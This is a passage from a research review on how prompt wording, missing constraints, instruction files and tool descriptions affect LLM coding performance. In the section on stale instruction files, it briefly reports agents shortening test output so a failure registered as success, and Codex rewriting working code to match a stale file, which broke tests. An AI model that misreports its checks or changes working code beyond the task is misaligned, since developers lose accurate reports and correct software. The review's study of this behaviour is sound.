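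The second set is the 52 problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved only with vaguer vocabulary. Akli and colleagues attribute 14 of these repairs to new variable names that disrupted a memorised solution, 14 to general terms, such as "network" instead of "graph", that led the model to a better algorithm, and 5 to looser wording about the algorithm. In 7 cases, a new function name led the model to restructure its program, which happened to remove an unrelated bug. In another 5, a reworded input description fixed how the input was read. A further 4 repairs came from wording that was clearer than the original, such as "divisors smaller than x", so they are evidence for precision. The remaining 3 have no clear cause.

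These classifications cover every repair for one model and one mutation, but the paper's conclusion wrongly presents them as an analysis of the 47 problems on which several models improved.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers looked for causes only after seeing which programs had changed from wrong to right. The two prompts always differ by the mutation, so there is always a difference that could be named as the cause. Akli and colleagues assigned a clear cause to all but 7 of the 106 repairs, yet formatting noise apparently repaired about as many problems per model as a missing constraint did. They also don't report a similar analysis of the 69 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 stopped solving after the same kind of deletion. If annotators could explain those failures just as readily, we would learn little from the explanations about why programs change.

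The types of deleted constraint are hard to interpret for the same reason. Deleting a constraint repaired 27 problems for at least two models, and the deleted constraint was a range of values in 12 of them and a size limit in 8. These counts would be informative only if such limits made up a smaller share of all the deletions, and Akli and colleagues don't report that share.

### Do familiar words bring back wrong solutions?

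Akli and colleagues think that other words and numbers, as well as function names, can make a model recall a memorized solution. The model then misses how the new problem differs, whereas vaguer wording makes it work from the problem itself.

Models do sometimes rely on memory in this way. *X-Coder* (2026), a study of contest programming, prints the reasoning of a model that was running out of space. The model stopped trying to derive an answer and tried to translate what it called a known accepted solution from C++ into Python. However, a lack of space triggered this retrieval, rather than a word in the prompt.

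Roh and colleagues found models solving the familiar version of a problem even though the instructions had changed. They had another model reverse the goal of each problem but left the tests unchanged, so a program could pass only by ignoring the reversal. In one problem, the original task was to count passengers older than 60. Qwen2.5-Coder still counted them after the reversal and so passed the tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash reverted to the known solution of another problem after a milder change.

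In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared different presentations of Codeforces problems. They asked a Qwen3 model to work out the answer for a particular input by reasoning, and did not ask for a program. The table shows how often, in percent, the model tried to write code anyway.

| Presentation | Correct answers | Attempts to write code | Correct when it wrote code | Correct when it didn't |
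| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original problem | 23.8 | 38.7 | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| Background story removed | 34.4 | 29.9 | 30.6 | 36.0 |
| Retold in a new everyday setting | 42.2 | 0.7 | 15.0 | 42.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the contest format prompts the model to recall program templates when it should be reasoning. The format clearly prompts it to write code, but this accounts for little of the improvement. If the model had written no code for any of the original problems and had matched its 27.2% accuracy on those where it wrote none, its score would have risen by 3.4 points, whereas the new settings raised it by 18.4. Recall may also affect reasoning that contains no code, or the retold questions may be easier. Accuracy rose to 61.8% in a fourth version, which a model wrote more freely, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overly simple test cases.

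Retrieval is therefore a real behaviour and a plausible cause of some repairs. It can also help, as the losses from renaming functions on HumanEval suggest. But the evidence does not prove that particular constraints led to the wrong programs that Akli and colleagues examined. They acknowledge that the improvements could be coincidental or have other causes, and describe their study as "hypothesis-generating rather than hypothesis-confirming".

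Researchers could run a controlled test with the prediction fixed in advance. For the road problem, they could write four versions of the prompt: the original, one without the length limit, one without the overflow warning, and one that replaces the limit with a harmless line of equal length. They would then count how many programs sampled from each version subtract the longest road. If the limit triggers this mistake, it should be common in the two versions that keep the limit and rare in the other two. About 40 programs per version would usually be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 20%. Repeating the test on dozens of problems, chosen without looking at earlier repairs, would show how often constraints mislead models.

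### Retelling the problem as a story

If separate fields of a specification can mislead a model, continuous prose might work better. In *StoryCoder*, a model chooses a type of algorithm and a literary genre, then retells a programming problem as a story. Each story has three parts: a task overview, the constraints and the examples. For example, a limit on the input might become a rule of a fantasy kingdom.

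Eleven models wrote ten programs per problem under each of two conditions. In one, all ten programs came from the original prompt. In the other, they came from five different stories, each used once alone and once with the original text. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten programs worked. The reported average gain from using the stories is 18.7% of the original score. Averaged over all models, the score rose by about 7 percentage points on HumanEval, 6 on LiveCodeBench and 9 on Codeforces.

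Rewording alone doesn't explain the gains from stories. The study also tested ordinary paraphrases on nine of the models. The eight open models among them averaged 26.4% on LiveCodeBench with the original prompts, 27.2% with paraphrases and 32.2% with stories. Coherence also seemed to matter. Prompts that combined an overview, constraints and examples from three different stories about the same problem gave better results than the original prompt but worse results than a single story. Unsuitable genres, such as an insurance claim form or a gravestone inscription, also reduced the benefit.

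But the method does more than change the layout. In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the stories for the eight open models, so its understanding of each problem may have helped them. When open models wrote the stories instead, the average LiveCodeBench score was between 26.1% and 29.4%, depending on which model wrote them. The three commercial models wrote their own stories and still improved, but they had an extra step to analyse the problem and choose an algorithm.

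The advantage also depends on having several attempts. With one to four attempts per problem, stories didn't consistently beat the original prompt, so someone who wants a single program has little reason to expect a benefit. Newer models also gained less. With five attempts at each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems, combining the stories with the original text helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve one more problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 three more and GPT-5.4-mini four more.

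These results suggest that it helps to explain how the parts of a problem fit together. They don't show that separate fields are harmful, because the stories keep the overview, constraints and examples in labelled parts. In *StoryCoder*, adding the original text to the story raised the open models' average scores with five attempts from 83.6% to 87.7% on HumanEval and from 28.1% to 30.0% on LiveCodeBench, and the commercial models' averages rose as well. The paper also mentions cases where the story alone did better, and suggests that parts of the original text may distract models.

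The results from Roh and colleagues are too inconsistent to show whether rewriting problems as stories helps models. Stories helped eight of nine models according to the overall scores, but only two, and only slightly, according to the scores broken down by difficulty. Akli and colleagues cite the study as finding that narrative rewording produced a gain of up to 35.3 points, but that gain came from a different change, which altered the examples.

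### Details that look like requirements

Irrelevant information can mislead a model even if it contradicts nothing. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) studied models that translate a problem into formal constraints for a solver. In one problem about arranging advertising panels, the researchers added that "some panel arrangements may not be feasible" because of occasional misalignment during cutting. The stated goal didn't mention misalignment, but Claude 4 and GPT-4 added constraints for it. DeepSeek-R1 left it out, on the grounds that the description gave no specific rule. A human might also hesitate, since the sentence sounds like a restriction.

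Roh and colleagues added supposedly irrelevant constraints to LiveCodeBench problems, such as a statement that the input is a palindrome. In the results by difficulty, all nine models did worse, by between 2 and 64 points, but the overall scores again conflict with this, showing gains for six models. Some of the constraints may also have been relevant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how well each kind of rewrite preserved the original logic from 1 to 10, and these averaged only 3.8, compared with 8.9 for the stories. In 11 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved a problem only with the added constraint, and Roh and colleagues suggest that some additions spelled out an assumption the original had left unstated.

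Instructions about how to answer can also have a cost. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, combined three kinds of instruction in HumanEval+ prompts: an output format (none, JSON or XML), a persona (none, a developer or a senior expert) and a degree of urgency (none, moderate or extreme). Testing all 27 combinations on five OpenAI models shows whether the effects simply add up. They calculated

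interaction = actual score − (baseline + effect of format + effect of persona + effect of urgency),

where each effect comes from using that instruction alone. For example, if a model scores 80% at baseline and the three effects are −2, +1 and 0 points, the prediction is 79%. An actual score of 69% means an interaction of −10 points.

In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the combinations lowered scores by 3 to 12 points more than the separate effects predicted. The worst case was GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency, at −12.2 points, or 20 of the 164 problems. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were resistant to the effect, and the reasoning model o3-mini did better when it had to use a structured format. Extra instructions therefore do not harm every model, but testing them one at a time can miss a loss that appears only when they are combined.

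### More fields, more places for mistakes

Every field added to a specification can itself contain an error. If each of n fields has an independent chance q of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each of six fields independently has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 26%. Six fields also form 15 pairs, any of which may conflict. Repeating a rule also adds opportunities for conflict. The rich version of second_largest gives the rule about repeated numbers in three places. If the user later decides that repeats should count, they must change all three, and missing one creates a contradiction.

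One prompt in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) accidentally contains contradictory constraints. It requires CSS Modules, a way of styling web pages that needs a separate file, but also requires all the output to be in a single file. In the same study, models almost never violated constraints that matched their usual way of writing code, but violated those that went against it in 8% to 11% of cases. Users therefore have most reason to check whether the output meets their unusual requirements.

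Whether a field is worth adding depends on how likely it is to be wrong. If a correct field raises the score by g points and a wrong one lowers it by l points, adding the field helps on average when

q < g / (g + l).

The experiment by Liang and colleagues on correct and wrong examples gives a rough estimate of how often examples can be wrong before they do more harm than good. On HumanEval+, correct examples raised the score by 1.3 points and wrong ones lowered it by 15.6, so examples help only if they are wrong less than about 8% of the time. On MBPP+, where the descriptions are shorter, correct examples added 8.5 points and wrong ones removed 10.7, which puts the threshold at about 44%. The real thresholds are probably higher, because all the examples in the experiment's wrong prompts were wrong, whereas a user's mistake may affect only one. The same reasoning applies to contracts, which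 models often write incorrectly.

Someone writing a prompt can first check whether omitting a constraint could lead to a program that is wrong or too slow. Omitting "distinct" from the request for the second largest number could do so, as could omitting the maximum length of a list if that length rules out a slow algorithm. It is reasonable to omit the upper limit on road lengths in Python, though the limit would matter in a language whose integers can overflow. It isn't reasonable to delete constraints in the hope of a better program, because even on LiveCodeBench the deletions broke more solutions than they repaired.

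The remaining constraints should agree with everything else in the prompt. The user can check this by working through each example by hand using the written rules, and should repeat the check whenever a rule changes. It also helps to say which part of the prompt takes priority if two parts conflict, and to ask the model to report the conflict before it writes code.

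## Does the effect hold beyond short programming problems?

Missing requirements also cause failures in writing tasks and larger software jobs. But models that work as agents can recover part of what a prompt leaves out, because they can open files, run commands and sometimes ask questions. Few studies of these tasks test whether a richer description makes the same defect less harmful. No published study appears to have tested this for tool descriptions or mathematical problems.

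### Requirements for advice and writing

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied prompts for three tasks that have no single right answer: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected 20 requirements for each task from published prompts, a model's list of likely failures and mistakes in sample outputs. For example, travel advice might have to include a weather warning. A Python script or a second model checked each response against each requirement, and the model's judgments matched human judgments 95.6% of the time.

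Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, and the selection rotated so the researchers could compare responses to prompts that did and didn't state a given requirement. When a prompt left out a requirement, the share of responses that met it fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

Models often met unstated requirements. Each case combined one requirement, one model and one prompt, and in 41.1% of cases more than 98% of the responses met the unstated requirement. The share of cases was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as the weather warning. Requirements of this second kind resemble the edge cases in a programming task, which a brief description also tends to omit.

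Results for unstated requirements were less stable too. When the rest of the prompt changed, the share of responses meeting an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. An update lowered the score by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the rate for stated ones. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim, unless the prompt asked for it.

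The ten stated requirements didn't prevent the average loss of 22.6 points. The researchers had removed near-duplicates from the list, so the stated requirements rarely implied the missing one. The loss therefore fits the redundancy explanation.

### Stating every requirement at once

Models follow each requirement less reliably as the list grows, so stating everything in the prompt has a drawback. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's score for using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points.

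An average per requirement also gives a higher score than a measure like Pass@1, which counts a single lapse as failure. If lapses were independent, a response would meet all 19 requirements about 5% of the time at 85% per requirement (0.85^19), and 78% of the time at 98.7%. The true figures are probably higher, because lapses tend to occur in the same responses.

A shorter list of requirements can work better. Yang and colleagues used a search procedure to choose which requirements to state for Llama 3.3 70B, then scored the responses against the full list. The average score rose from 79.7% to 83.5%, and the prompts were more than 40% shorter. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, while travel advice improved by less than a point. Another procedure mainly reordered the list and merged related items, which raised the average to 85.5%. Layout may therefore matter more for a long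 list than it did for the short programming tasks. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may handle longer lists.

### Classes without their documentation

Removing documentation had a much smaller effect on larger pieces of code. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on 400 Python classes from public projects. A class groups related functions, called methods, with the data they share. The models wrote each class from a skeleton that gave the names and parameters of its methods. The skeleton included all the original documentation (docstrings), a random selection with about 60% of the text, or none.

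The share of tests passed was 0.15% to 3.13% lower when documentation was missing than with full docstrings, depending on the model, the set of classes and how much was missing. Only two differences were statistically significant. One of the paper's tables gives the number of comparisons as 56, but the text gives 28, which matches seven models, two sets of classes and two comparisons for each.

The effect is probably real, because all 28 differences favour full docstrings, but it is small. Removing every docstring made the result worse in 9% of cases, made it better in 4%, and left the rest unchanged.

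The names in the skeletons may have supplied some of the missing information. For example, one class is called SubdomainMiddleware and has a method called get_domain_for_request, which suggests much of what the class does. But the skeletons always kept the names and parameters, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. The rest of the project can't have helped, because these prompts didn't include it.

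Another explanation is that the models failed most tests even with full documentation. They passed only 25% to 34% of the tests for these classes, compared with 84% to 89% on an artificial benchmark. If a model fails because it doesn't know the project's other code, removing the docstrings can't do much more harm. A similar limit applied to the hard problems in LiveCodeBench. The tests may also have missed some of the harm, because they were automatically generated and covered only 59% of the code's branches on average.

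In a further experiment on the 200 newest classes, Rahman and colleagues added two similar classes from other projects to the prompt. This raised the share of tests passed by 4.25 points with partial docstrings, 3.58 with none and 1.55 with full ones. The added classes aren't part of the specification, but the experiment includes the four conditions needed to calculate protection. For partial docstrings, protection is 4.25 − 1.55 = 2.7 points.

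At least some of the 2.7 points is probably noise. Without the added classes, partial docstrings lowered performance by only about 0.8 points, so the results, taken literally, mean that models given similar classes did better with partial documentation than with full documentation.

### Bug reports with parts missing

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could look for missing information themselves. They used 381 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent fixes a bug or adds a feature in a real software project. They sorted the sentences of each task description into fields and removed the fields one at a time. The agents could run commands in the project for up to 100 steps but couldn't ask questions. The table averages the published results of four models on 192 bug reports.

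| Contents of the bug report | Bugs fixed |
| --- | --- |
| Original text | 56.3% |
| Same information in a casual style | 56.2% |
| Additional information removed | 54.5% |
| Environment details also removed | 55.2% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug also removed | 54.4% |
| Desired behaviour also removed | 46.4% |

Only the last deletion did much harm, lowering each model's score by 7 to 9 points. An agent can often reproduce a failure and look up software versions by itself, which may be why those fields added so little. The desired behaviour is harder to discover. If a user reports only that a program crashes on empty input, the right fix might be to return an empty result or to show a clear error message. The agent may not be able to tell which from the existing code, because that code contains the bug.

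Kim and colleagues removed the desired-behaviour field last, so the 8-point average loss was measured on reports that were already brief. They found that this field also helped when combined with others, which means the other details don't fully replace it. The loss might still be smaller in a fuller report.

Real users rarely supply this information. Of 718 real requests to coding agents, 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with minor context such as a link. When Kim and colleagues reduced all 381 descriptions to match such requests, the scores of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 points. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and by 3.7 on new features. A feature request usually describes the desired behaviour already. Most of the agents took slightly more steps with the shorter requests, but the extra work didn't make up for the missing information. The seven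 models didn't include the strongest available.

### Instruction files for agents

Many software projects include an instruction file for agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with test commands, coding conventions and a guide to the folders. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents with and without such files. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, while model-written files lowered it by 0.5 points on one benchmark and 2 on another. None of these differences in success rate was statistically significant, but the model-written files raised costs by at least 20%.

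The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise almost never. The benefit may have been small partly because the tasks were already well specified. For the 138 tasks with developer-written files, a model had rewritten the descriptions to include the expected behaviour and a detailed specification. An instruction file might help more with a one-line request.

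Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. But the experiment had at most 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time.

An outdated instruction file contradicts the project, and the harm depends partly on whether the agent notices a failure when it follows the file. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated lines from real projects in 732 runs. One line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents ran the old command in 78 of 80 runs but usually found the new folder by searching. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether the line was outdated, corrected or absent.

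With the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still needed about two extra tool calls (single actions such as a search or a command) per run. The agents also shortened the command's output in a way that made the failure register as a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. A measure like Pass@1 would not show this, because the final program was correct.

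Following an outdated coding convention often produces no error, so the agent gets no such signal. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects whose instruction files asked for one convention while all the code used another. For example, a file might ask for messages to be written with Python's print function in a project that uses a logging system. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but still usually followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex changed working code to fit the file, which made the project's original tests fail in 17 of them.

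Adding one sentence that gave the existing code priority over the documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all tests then passed. A stated order of priority had also helped when tests contradicted a written specification. But following the documentation isn't always a mistake, since a team may have written it to change the convention. Apart from the rewrites that broke tests, these results mainly show which source the agents follow.

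### When the agent can ask

If the missing requirement isn't in the project, the agent has to ask someone. In part of the SWE-Clar study, Li and colleagues gave two models the same incomplete client requests under three conditions. The table shows the share of tasks in which the finished software passed every test.

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions before coding | Full requirements from the start |
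| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap in scores between no questions and full requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The scores without questions are low partly because some requests don't say how to start the software or what form its output should take. The tests depend on those details, just as the tests for short programs depend on the right number of arguments.

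The nine models in the main experiment sometimes misunderstood requirements even after the client had fully explained them. When Li and colleagues later questioned each model about these requirements, it got 2.8% to 6.4% of them wrong. The simulated client had access to the complete requirements, and another model checked its replies. Real clients may answer less clearly or not know what they want.

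### Defective tool descriptions

An agent calls a tool, such as a hotel search, by relying on a prose description and a schema that lists the tool's parameters and their types. The two can contradict each other. *SPRING-5* (2026) examines 121 failed calls and attributes 50 of them to descriptions that recommend a value the schema doesn't allow. In one music search, the schema requires the year to be a whole number, but the description tells callers to enter "dontcare" to include every year. The count doesn't show how many of these calls would succeed if the contradictions were fixed.

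In a controlled test, *RubricRefine* (2026) gave GPT-4o tools with incorrect documentation. It replaced every parameter name in the documentation with a generic one, such as arg0, but left the tools unchanged. An ordinary agent coped fairly well because it could often infer the correct usage. The errors did more harm to a method that turned the documentation into pass-or-fail criteria, because it treated the wrong names as binding and changed its calls to match them. A contract derived from a defective task description carries the same risk.

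Other studies vary either the documentation or the defect. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) compares prose documentation with typed schemas, and *ToolRobustBench* (2026) alters tool names and descriptions to different degrees. No published experiment appears to test the same defect in both a brief and a rich description of the same tool.

Such an experiment would also need to check that the tools match their original descriptions. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found that at least 5 of the 25 data-changing tools in one benchmark do not. In another benchmark, the documentation says customers can buy extra mobile data only for an active phone line, but the tool also accepts suspended lines. On test cases built to isolate this fault, the benchmark rewarded the forbidden purchase and failed a corrected version of the tool. An agent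 that followed the stated precondition could therefore lose points.

### Mathematical problems with a missing premise

A missing premise in a mathematical problem changes what counts as a correct response. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) follows the usual rule that a model should answer if the premises are sufficient and decline if they aren't. Under this rule, a guess is wrong even if it matches the number in the original problem, whereas in the programming experiments a lucky guess about a missing requirement passes the tests. Results from the two fields therefore can't be combined into one measure of robustness.

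Models seem to detect a gap more easily when it prevents them from calculating an answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) introduces 274 mathematical, logical and everyday problems with six kinds of missing or conflicting premise. Several models did comparatively well when a number was missing, but changes to a condition or qualifier, which still let a model calculate an answer, remained difficult.

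*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives an example with 14 items and no price. When the question added only that the seller, Jones, was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total in dollars. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered $42. The paper treats this as a failure because the price appears nowhere in the original problem, but the question supplies the price, and many people would answer the same way. Models made clearer mistakes on questions about a text passage, where they sometimes claimed that the passage contained a premise that only the question had introduced.

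No published study appears to remove the same premise from both a brief and a redundant version of a mathematical problem, though this would be simple to do. The redundant version could say that each item costs $3 and that five items cost $15. Without the first statement, a model could still work out the price per item from the second, whereas in the brief version it should say that the price is missing.
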